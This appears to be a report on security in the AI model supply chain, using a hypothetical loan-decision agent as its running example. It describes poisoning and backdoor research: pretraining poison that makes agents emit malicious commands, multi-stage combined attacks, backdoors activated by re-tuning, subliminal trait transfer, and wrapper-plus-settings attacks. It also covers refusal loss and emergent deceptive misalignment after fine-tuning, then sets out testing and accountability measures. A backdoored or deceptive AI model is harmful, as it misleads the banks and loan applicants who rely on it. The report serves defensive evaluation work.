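|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

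The 92.7% is the share of 995 test requests for which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 runs, not the chance that it misbehaves each time it meets the trigger. That measure suits an attacker whose trigger comes up repeatedly across many users. For a fraudster who can submit only one loan application, the relevant figure is the single-run rate of 50.9%.

The number of tries matters most when the single-try rate is low. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)³². A backdoor that works 5% of the time would have an 81% chance of working at least once. At a single-try rate of 50.9%, the formula gives practically 100%, yet about 7% of the requests never produced the command in 32 tries, so some requests must set off the backdoor much more easily than others. Someone testing for a backdoor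 may learn more from trying many different requests than from repeating one.

The finished agents showed almost no sign of the backdoor in normal use, so a customer comparing them with an unpoisoned agent on everyday work would have no reason to suspect them. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, they never produced the malicious command. On other tasks without the trigger, it appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents picked the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for an unpoisoned agent.

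In the largest model, the clean training made the backdoor trigger more often. The 32-try rate averaged 30.2% straight after pre-training, rose to 92.0% after training on example answers and stayed there through the later stages. According to the researchers, the rate started low because the base model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. In one of the three runs, the base model produced the command on only 1.3% of requests, but all three runs were above 80% after the next stage. A provider could therefore test a base checkpoint, honestly report almost nothing wrong, and pass on a backdoor that appears once a customer trains the model to follow instructions.

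The form of the poison made a large difference. The documents behind the table stated the attacker's rule as a plain fact. For example, a note on a software change mentioned that a certain path now runs a set-up script. When the team instead used fake conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the 32-try rate in the largest model was only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of responding but not a false belief. This explanation fits the results, though they did not test it separately. The documents are also hard to filter out, because one that states a false fact looks much like any other technical document.

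Other variations of the attack were much weaker. When the trigger was a meaningless string, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it, the success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 10.5% in 32 tries and 1.8% in one. With only 2,500 poisoned documents for this trigger, the 32-try rate was 1.4% in a single training run. With 250, it was zero in every configuration the team tried. Anthropic had warned that the 250-document result might not hold for behaviour more complex than gibberish, and it evidently does not hold for running commands.

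An attacker would therefore need to get far more than 250 pages into a provider's data to match the 92.7%. The team also added its documents directly to a finished corpus, so a provider's filters could not remove any. Even so, the backdoor survived clean training on far more data than the modifier's 5,000 loan files. The modifier would be unwise to expect those files to remove the backdoor, although the team did not test further re-tuning by another company.

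### Why clean training removed a different backdoor

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, got what looks like the opposite result. They planted their backdoor during post-training, in four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The training set had 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. In 90 of these refusals (2%), they added the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. The model then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that included the sentence.

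The researchers then trained the poisoned models on clean preference data, using two common methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a separate reward model to score answers as people would, then trains the main model to earn high scores. With either method, the attack success rate fell to near zero at every model size.

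The papers' results are consistent because the clean training addressed the backdoored behaviour in only one of the experiments. Both teams took their preference pairs from the same public Anthropic dataset, which favours harmless answers. In the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, those pairs taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which the backdoor had made it stop doing. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the same kind of data did not cover file paths or downloads, and the 32-try rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

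The two studies also differ in other ways. Hu and colleagues spread their poison through the whole of pre-training, while Sanderson and colleagues used at most a few hundred examples at a later stage. Their DPO training also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times as large. They tested 250 requests without reporting repeated tries, so a backdoor that worked on 1.8% of single tries would have looked close to zero. The match between the clean data and the hidden behaviour seems most likely to be the main reason for the different results, but neither team varied it while keeping everything else the same.

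If that is the reason, the loan modifier can roughly guess what its clean files might remove. Genuine files show lenders turning down applicants with many missed payments, so a backdoor that approves such applicants might fade. The files contain nothing about running commands or sending records to outside addresses, so a backdoor that did either would probably survive.

### The single-attacker illusion

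Clean preference training produced the near-zero result by suppressing the backdoor without removing it, so a modifier could wrongly conclude that the model was clean. Sanderson and colleagues tested this by also poisoning the preference data, swapping the preferred and rejected answers whenever the trigger sentence appeared. In the PPO version, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect on a model trained on clean example answers, and poisoning 2% of the refusal examples had almost no effect when clean PPO training followed. Doing both sharply raised the attack success rate in the larger models.

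Testing the stages one at a time underestimates the overall danger, because each attack looks negligible when the tester assumes that every other stage is clean. This has been called the "single-attacker illusion."

The illusion was weaker with DPO, where the main lesson is that poisoned preference data is dangerous by itself. Poisoned example answers had no effect after clean DPO training, even when 4% of the refusals were poisoned. But in the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave an attack success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 2% gave 100%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs also gave 100%. The paper treats this split as the same budget as poisoning 1.5% of one dataset, although the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes.

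The PPO result also did not hold in every setup. The attack failed completely on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. When a clean DPO stage came between the poisoned examples and the poisoned PPO stage, the backdoor largely disappeared and the later poisoning did not revive it.

Both halves of the successful attack used the same trigger. When the researchers gave the two attackers different triggers, the PPO version showed no measurable effect from one and almost none from the other. Attackers who don't know each other are therefore unlikely to combine their attacks by accident. The realistic danger is one attacker with access to two datasets, such as someone at a labelling contractor that sells example answers to one company in the chain and preference marks to another. Both companies may be unaware that they share a supplier.

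Sanderson and colleagues leave the combination of pre-training and post-training poisoning to future work. This is the combination most relevant to a provider and a modifier, because it spans the model's hand-over from one to the other.

### Backdoors that clean re-tuning switches on

Older studies also found that whether a backdoor survives re-tuning depends on its kind. *BadPre* (2021) argued that a customer's re-tuning would not erase a backdoor from a base language model, because the customer lacks the malicious examples needed to notice it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested three kinds in an image classifier trained on German road signs and re-tuned on Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, and one written directly into the weights vanished after a single pass through the new data. A backdoor built into the network's structure remained, since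 re-tuning changes only the weights. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that re-tuning on clean data could weaken backdoors that made a language model output long, exact pieces of text such as program code.

An attacker who controls the weights can also plan for the re-tuning. In *Watch your steps* (2025), the attacker simulates a customer's re-tuning while training the model, and adjusts the weights so that the hidden behaviour appears only after re-tuning. The released model does well on safety tests, but once a customer re-tunes it, it may start advertising a product, refusing normal requests or complying with harmful ones. The attacker doesn't need to know what data the customer will use, because almost any dataset that doesn't conflict with the hidden behaviour can trigger it. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a similar attack on image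 models, though its attacker has to guess what kind of task the customer has in mind.

Re-tuning can even set off an attack by accident. *All-in-One* (2026) describes re-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two clean datasets. The model contained a dormant backdoor designed to be activated by other changes to the model. With Wikipedia text, the backdoor's attack success rate reached 93% within 100 training steps and was 95% after 400. With programming exercises, it peaked at 14% and was back to zero by step 400. The experiment does not explain the difference, so a modifier could not tell in advance which outcome to expect.

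These attacks put the modifier in an awkward position. The provider's model passed its tests, the modifier's data was clean, and the bad behaviour began right after the modifier's work. Anyone going by the timing would blame the modifier. To defend itself, it could re-tune a different base model on the same files and show that the behaviour does not appear. (Re-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals when nobody has planted anything, so a change in behaviour is not proof of an attack.)

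### How clean data can strengthen poison

When a modifier buys data from several suppliers, the good files can strengthen the effect of any bad ones instead of diluting it. In the cheating experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the rate of misaligned answers was about 7% with poison alone and 16% when poison made up a fifth of the data.

In the clearest demonstration in the full paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then trained it on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, and it answered 72% of questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, but never for anyone else. Training for just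 as long on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, so the German answers depended on adding the ordinary lists.

Clarke and colleagues put their explanation, that clean examples supply the contrast which singles out the trigger, into a simple statistical model. Here the task is continuing a list and the trigger is the name. The share of the hidden behaviour that appears when someone uses the trigger is

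L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. Training also tends to keep the AI model close to its original behaviour. The mathematical model represents this tendency as extra imaginary examples without the hidden behaviour, of which *a* contain only the task and *c* contain only the trigger.

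With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. Because the constants are illustrative, the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not a test of the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why 50,000 or more poisoned lists taught a smaller model to answer in German with no clean data.

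The experiments do support the claim about resemblance. In the cheating experiment, replacing the matching clean examples with general instructions cut the misalignment rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with maths problems cut it to 6.0%. Loan files all look alike, so clean ones are the kind of data most likely to strengthen the effect of poisoned ones hidden among them. But the 8-billion-parameter model needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the German backdoor, so 50 bad loan files might be too few for this effect.

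Clean data helps the attacker only in some cases. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made no difference, and other work in which drawing a quarter of the data from an unbiased model nearly stopped a hidden preference from spreading. A buyer therefore can't set a general limit, such as 1% poisoned data, and treat anything below it as safe.

### Traits that pass through ordinary-looking data

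The number lists work because of subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described a year earlier in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their best-known example, a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on them came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can spread the same way, and nobody reading the numbers would find anything about owls or harmful aims.

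This matters to any modifier that uses one model to write training examples for another. Suppose the loan modifier uses a poisoned copy of the 8-billion-parameter model to write practice applications, then trains its own copy on them. The modifier could read every application and still pass the hidden trait on to its own copy.

Standard subliminal learning requires both models to start from the same weights, so using a model from another family should help prevent it, but may not be enough. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes poisoned data that made models from OpenAI, Google and the OLMo family favourable towards a chosen subject. Some of the data contained hints, such as a set meant to promote Stalin that kept returning to "forging ahead", but the post's tests suggest that these hints do not explain the effect.

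Removing the obvious examples of an unwanted trait from the training data may not be enough either. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) cites work in which models trained on another model's answers picked up traits such as political censorship, even after researchers had filtered out the documents that plainly showed those traits. A modifier should therefore record which model wrote its training data and treat that model as one of its suppliers.

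### Harmless-looking files that combine

Parts can also combine after training has finished. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that uses two files developers often download with a model: a wrapper, which is code that builds the prompt and tidies up the answer, and a settings file. The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper and puts matching codes in the settings file. When the wrapper runs, it compares the marker with the codes and alters the model's answer only if they match. Despite its name, the attack does not involve training data. In the loan case, it could change a "refuse" to an "approve" before the answer reaches the bank.

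The researchers tested this attack on 15 models, using harmless changes such as an added banner. In the main test, which covered five models, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. It still appeared in 75% to 82% when the defence checked signatures on the model's weights and software packages but not on the wrapper and settings. Signing every file in the bundle blocked the attack.

The high success rates are not surprising, because code that handles every answer can also change it. The attack also needs a secret key on the customer's system, which requires more access than publishing two files. Still, Arif and colleagues show that checking the weights, or reading each file separately, can miss a change that depends on two files together. If the modifier supplies the settings and the integrator supplies the wrapper, neither would normally review the pair.

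### How far results from small models carry

The loan model has 8 billion parameters, which is within the range of most of these experiments, though those by Hu and colleagues stopped at 4 billion. The largest commercial models are far bigger than any model tested. Success rose with size in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, and only the smallest model resisted the PPO attack, so larger models may well be more vulnerable. But the trend in the agents is based on only three sizes, and at 1.7 billion parameters the 32-try rate ranged from 24% to 84% between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

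The researchers themselves also chose the triggers, wrote the poisoned examples and made sure they reached the training data. A real attacker would have to get past filters and guess what else the provider will train on. But some of these attacks were deliberately simple. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, did not tune their trigger sentence to work better, as a determined attacker might. The percentages show what can happen, but a bank can't use them as the probability that its own agent contains a backdoor.

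A modifier can get evidence about whether its own re-tuning removes backdoors by running an experiment like the one in a 2025 paper. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* plants a backdoor before release, re-tunes the model on clean data for the same task, and then re-tunes it again on programming and maths. The loan modifier could plant a harmless backdoor in a spare copy of the base model, run its normal re-tuning and see whether the backdoor survives. This would test the modifier's claim that re-tuning cleans the model in at least one known case, though it would not reveal whether the real base model is poisoned.

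### When every party passes its own check

In the loan case, every company could tell the truth about its own work and the bank could still end up with a backdoored agent.

| Party | True statement | How the agent could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | "A model trained on our files alone behaves normally." | The modifier's clean files bring out the hidden behaviour |
| Provider | "Our base checkpoint shows almost no sign of a backdoor." | Later training brings it out |
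| Host | "These weights match the provider's copy." | The provider's copy already contained the backdoor |
| Modifier | "Every loan file is genuine." | The backdoor was in the base model |
| Integrator | "We verified the weights and read each file." | The wrapper and settings file act together |
| Bank | "The agent handled 1,000 past applications correctly." | None of them contained the trigger |

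A contract that collects these six statements would leave nobody responsible for the finished agent, even though it would look thorough. The modifier's promise that its loan files are clean doesn't cover the re-tuned model. Somebody has to be responsible for the combination as well as the parts. The modifier is best placed to answer for the re-tuned weights, because it holds both the final data mixture and the resulting model, and the integrator is best placed to answer for the assembled agent.

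Neither of them can do this with only a "pass" result. The modifier needs to know what training the provider did after pre-training, which stage the provider tested, and how many tries it allowed per test. The modifier also needs to know who supplied the preference data, because a shared contractor is the most likely route to the combined attack that Sanderson and colleagues describe.

Combined attacks also make it harder to say who caused the harm. In the PPO experiment, both datasets were poisoned, and cleaning either one would have prevented the attack. Each supplier could rerun the training with only the other's data cleaned, correctly report an attack rate near zero, and use that result to claim that its own poisoned data was harmless.

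## Checking what re-tuning does to a model's safeguards

Re-tuning can make a model less safe even when nobody has tampered with anything. Providers usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a modifier can weaken those refusals by training the model further on harmless data. The loan modifier's model might judge applications better than the original but also help a loan officer invent an excuse for rejecting someone because of their religion.

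### Why harmless training weakens refusals

If none of the 5,000 loan files contains a harmful request, re-tuning on them never rewards the model for refusing one, so the weights behind its refusals can drift. Every file also shows the model doing what the user wants.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, proposed both explanations and gave an early demonstration. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo separately on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers, for one pass each. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. Training on Alpaca raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly raised it from 4.5%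 to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. Fraud and economic harm were among the categories where safety consistently worsened most, which should worry a lender.

Researchers can see part of the effect of re-tuning inside a model. Each layer turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, and the average difference between the lists for harmful and harmless prompts gives a "refusal direction". Adding this direction makes a model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7b-Chat with a version re-tuned on medical data. In the re-tuned model, the lists for harmful and harmless prompts were more alike, and the layer studied produced about a quarter less of the refusal signal. Changes to that layer's own weights caused almost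 none of the loss, so the damage must have happened in earlier layers.

### Losses in medical, legal and financial models

Newer models have the same problem. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, making one pass through each harmless dataset. The table gives each model's average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests, and the change in percentage points after re-tuning.

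| Model | Before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 re-tuned models refused less often than before. The subject of the training data alone doesn't predict the size of the drop, since training on code lowered one Llama model's refusal rate by 64.5 points and Qwen3's by almost nothing. The averages also obscure large differences between test sets. After medical training, the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests in one test set and only 22.1% in another.

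In a test very close to the loan case, Seth and colleagues also re-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its score for decision quality rose from 0.341 to 0.524. Its refusals of general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop many companies would probably accept. But its refusals of prompts that tried to make it break fair-lending rules fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of its answers that gave reasons based on sex, religion or another protected attribute rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

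These fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test probably had only 24 prompts, and refusals fell from two to none. The base model was already failing the test badly before re-tuning, so a modifier that looked only at the change would have missed most of the problem.

Models re-tuned for medicine often become less safe too. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test built on Japanese medical conversations, a medical version of Qwen3 scored lower for safety than the original at both 8 billion parameters (4.50 versus 5.60) and 32 billion (4.85 versus 6.40). *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared answers to pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details. The medical version of Qwen3-8B gave biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs, and the original in 6 of 40. With so few pairs, the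 difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.11). Medical re-tuning doesn't always reduce safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its base models, while three other families were less safe than theirs.

Re-tuning on personal data, which loan files are full of, may weaken a model's safeguards more than re-tuning on other data. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes training models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real customer-support messages about bookings, the same number of records as the loan modifier has. The average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the damage was greatest when the messages contained personal data.

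Other researchers found much smaller losses. Paramkusham (2026) re-tuned models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, legal and financial data in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*. Google's Gemma-2 2B failed to refuse 1.5% of 200 harmful requests before re-tuning, compared with 11.8% after re-tuning on healthcare data, 4.3% on financial data and 2.2% on legal data. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen3 models for five passes through several datasets in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes and then declined, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended up about as safe as they had started.

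Seth and colleagues trained for one pass, around the point where Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the most harm, while Paramkusham trained for three. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, although the three teams also used different models, data and test questions.

Some of the apparent damage comes from scoring errors. Paramkusham at first found that a small Llama model failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests after legal training. But the scoring program searched for phrases like "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model used curly ones. The corrected figure was 10.2%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had a similar problem. Their models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge labeled many of these answers unsafe.

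Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that even trivial changes to the training set-up could shift safety results. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, a study of 100 models, reports that re-tuned models often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. A modifier could therefore find a test that makes almost any model look good, so it should choose its tests before it sees the results.

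### What limits the loss

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-grade answers after training fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples didn't help further. The rate was 22.1%, still far above the 5.5% measured before training. *DataRx* (2026) reports that models trained on more safety data generally refused more harmless requests as well, but that choosing the examples carefully reduced this problem.

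The safety examples have to show refusals. Paramkusham used the preferred answers from a well-known Anthropic dataset as safety data, but most of them are helpful replies to ordinary questions. Training Gemma-2 2B on these answers alone raised the rate at which it failed to refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%. When Paramkusham mixed them into the financial data, three runs that differed only in their random starting point had failure rates of 2%, 15% and 69.5%.

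A modifier can also repair the weights after training. Seth and colleagues re-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on one test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. SafeMerge, which blends selected layers back towards a safer reference model, raised the rate to 72.0% in about four seconds without reducing medical accuracy. A cruder repair at full strength cut it to 13.5%. For the credit-risk assistant, the best combination of repairs only returned the fair-lending refusal rate to its original 8.3%. Seth and colleagues work for Lexsi Labs, which sells commercial licences for the software, but they do report these failures.

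Chhabra and colleagues restored refusals by adding the base model's refusal direction to the re-tuned weights. In a financial version of Gemma-2 9B, this cut the rate of harmful answers to finance questions from 71.8% to 7.0% and raised needless refusals by only 1.3 points. In a financial version of Llama 2, the same kind of repair barely lowered the rate of such answers, from 8.5% to 7.1%. Trying such a repair takes little computation, but the modifier has to test the repaired model as it would any other new model.

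### When a narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a loss of refusals, where a model becomes more willing to grant harmful requests. A model with emergent misalignment may behave badly even when the user has asked for nothing harmful.

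Suppose the loan files came from a lender that routinely misled its customers about fees. Every file would be genuine, and the modifier would expect the model to become somewhat misleading about fees. If emergent misalignment occurred, the model would also become deceptive about other things.

Researchers have reproduced the effect in several model families and with very small adapters, but they disagree about how common it is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mainly in the DeepSeek and Qwen families above 200 billion parameters. On that evidence, the 8-billion-parameter loan model is at fairly low risk. But the counts depend heavily on method. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that scores for the same answers shift substantially with a different judge or threshold. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*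 (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, so a short list could easily miss it.

Stopping the training early seems to help prevent misalignment. In the *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* experiments, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, and early stopping prevented misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a case in which early stopping suppressed the misaligned behaviour without removing it, and another study in which three common remedies reduced the behaviour but it still appeared in particular contexts.

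A fix can also appear to work because of a quirk in the data. In the experiments behind *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. A company that thinks it has fixed a model it modified should test the model again with prompts in the format of the training data, as well as with ordinary questions.

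### Re-tuning on the provider's service or on downloaded weights

A modifier can often re-tune a model without downloading it, by uploading data to the provider, which runs the training and keeps the weights. In a January 2024 policy brief, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as offering this service or planning to.

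On its own service, the provider can screen the customer's training data, add its own refusal examples, test the re-tuned model and withdraw access if the customer misuses it. OpenAI was already screening customers' training data in 2023, according to Qi and colleagues. In *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies, Winsor and colleagues found that screening training examples or answers one at a time is fundamentally incomplete.

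Screening for harmful data would also do little to prevent the losses described in this section, because most of the data that caused them was harmless. Testing the finished model is more useful, but the provider is likely to test for general harms such as help with malware, and has no particular reason to check whether a loan model treats men and women alike. Unless the provider's terms promise such a test, the modifier should assume that it must run the test itself. Before uploading anything, the modifier should get the provider to state in writing which tests it runs on the re-tuned model, whether customers see the results, and whether it repeats the tests when it updates the base model.

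Once someone has downloaded the weights, the provider cannot do any of this screening or testing, and it cannot take the model back. It can still help by publishing its safety tests, the scoring method and the base model's results.

In exchange, the modifier can save a checkpoint after each training pass, go back to an earlier one and repair the weights directly. Customers of a paid service may not have checkpoints. For them, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends a lower learning rate where the customer can set one. In its experiments, this removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Some customers can't set the learning rate. On the service that Qi and colleagues used, they could change only the number of passes.

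### A before-and-after test for the loan model

The modifier, as the party that answers for the re-tuned weights, needs to run the tests at four points:

1. **Before training.** The modifier runs the provider's safety and security tests on the base model itself, since figures from a model card may come from a different scoring method. It adds tests for lending and writes down the limits that would stop a release.
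2. **During training.** It saves a checkpoint after each pass and runs a short version of the tests, because the last checkpoint may not be the safest.
3. **Before release.** It runs every test on the exact file it will deliver, both with the agent's system prompt and without it. A person reads a sample of the answers to catch scoring errors.
4. **After any later change.** Merging an adapter, converting the weights, repairing the model or moving to a new base version means running the tests again.

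The modifier should test the model with adversarial attacks as well as plain harmful requests. In tests by Chhabra and colleagues, a version of Llama 2 tuned for legal work refused all 100 plain requests, but an automated attack that adds text to the prompt succeeded 66% of the time. The modifier should also test every language the bank's customers use. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some combinations of training and test language, and that general ability scores did not reflect the increase.

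The numbers in this example are illustrative. The modifier runs each prompt once, except for the altered payslips, which it submits ten times each because a dishonest applicant could do the same.

| Test | Base model | Re-tuned model | Stop release if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses plain harmful requests (1,000) | 92% | 89% | The fall could exceed 5 points | Pass |
| Refuses disguised harmful requests (1,000) | 81% | 69% | The fall could exceed 5 points | Stop |
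| Refuses requests to break lending rules (300) | 62% | 40% | Below 95% | Stop |
| Changes its decision when only sex or religion changes (500 pairs) | 3% | 5% | Above 1% | Stop |
| Obeys an instruction hidden in a payslip at least once in ten tries (300) | 1% | 1% | Above 2% | Pass |
| Reveals personal details from the loan files (1,000) | 0% | 0% | Any case | Pass |
| Gives harmful answers to unrelated questions (500) | 0% | 0% | Any case that a person confirms | Pass |
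| Refuses ordinary lending questions (500) | 2% | 3% | A rise of more than 3 points | Pass |
| Makes the right decision on past applications (1,000) | 74% | 86% | Below 82% | Pass |

The first limit allows for chance. Suppose the re-tuned model answered 45 requests that the base model had refused, and refused 15 that the base model had answered. Refusals fell by a net 30 out of 1,000, or 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. The real fall is therefore probably between 1.5 and 4.5 points, which is under the limit.

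The five-point limit is a judgement, and a riskier product would need a stricter one. In Paramkusham's study, ordinary re-tuning raised failures to refuse by an average of 3.3 points among models that had safety training. A one-point limit would stop most releases, while a 20-point limit would allow some of the medical losses that Seth and colleagues measured. Training runs with the same data and settings also differed by up to 8 points in Paramkusham's study, so a pass for one trained model doesn't mean the next would pass.

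The lending tests have fixed limits because the base model fails them too. If the modifier measured only the change from the base model, a modified model could pass while discriminating as much as the original. The tests also need enough prompts. A model with no failures in 24 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 12%, compared with about 1% for a model with no failures in 300. The modifier also should not average the tests, since good results on ordinary questions would hide failures on lending.

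In this example, the modifier can't release the model. It could go back to an earlier checkpoint or train again with a few hundred examples of the model refusing to break lending rules, then rerun every test in the table. The modifier could release the model if refusals of disguised requests returned to 79%, refusals to break lending rules reached 97%, and decisions changed in only 0.6% of the pairs. A drop in accuracy from 86% to 84% would then be acceptable, but passing these tests would not rule out a backdoor.

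## Giving each security task one accountable owner

The modifier in the loan example will run its before-and-after tests only if it knows it is responsible for them. Cloud computing companies address this kind of problem with the "shared responsibility model", a list of which parts of a system the cloud company secures and which the customer does. Several organisations have adapted this approach to AI. It doesn't suit re-tuning well, because the customer changes the same component that the supplier should be securing.

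### How cloud companies divide the work

According to TechTarget, Amazon Web Services says it is responsible for security *of* the cloud, meaning the computers, storage and networks, while customers are responsible for security *in* the cloud, including their data.

How much security work a customer has to do depends on what it buys. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), it rents bare machines and looks after the operating system and everything that runs on it. With platform as a service (PaaS), it builds its own application from rented, ready-made components. With software as a service (SaaS), it uses a finished application, and the supplier handles most of the security. In every case, Microsoft leaves customers responsible for their data, devices, accounts and access management.

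This division works because the parts are separate. If a bank sets a weak password on a rented database, the cloud company's network doesn't change, and an investigator can usually tell whether the bank or the cloud company let an intruder in. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, says each party keeps complete control over its own part.

A re-tuned model has no such boundary. In the toy credit model, merging an adapter moved the weight on missed payments from −3 to −0.1. The provider can't secure a weight that someone else has changed, and the modifier can't explain why it started at −3. The loan model has 8 billion weights like this. Training on the modifier's loan files can weaken the refusals that the provider trained into the model, and a backdoor from the provider's data may appear only after the modifier's training.

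The cloud model also covers only two parties, the cloud company and its customer. According to Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, a customer that runs a model it chose on rented machines must secure the weights, and the cloud company is generally not responsible for the model's flaws. This division favors Oracle, which sells cloud services, but it is reasonable because the cloud company had no part in making the model. However, "the customer" might be the modifier, the integrator or the bank, and the cloud model doesn't divide the work among them.

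### The Coalition for Secure AI framework

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), extends the cloud model to AI. CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on 26 May 2026. The framework's main rule is that "there should be exactly one accountable party per activity".

The framework has eight roles: model providers, data providers, application developers, AI platform providers, companies that serve models, suppliers of agent platforms, AI system users, and AI system governance. AI system governance means the risk and compliance staff of the organisation that uses the system, so in the loan case the user and governance roles are both inside the bank.

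It also divides an AI system into five layers and uses a table to show what the customer is responsible for at each layer under four types of service.

| Layer | Finished AI application (SaaS) | AI platform (PaaS) | Agent platform (PaaS) | Rented machines (IaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage: policies, compliance, staff training | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
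| Information: data and who may use it | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Application: the software built around the model | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Platform: the services that run the model | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
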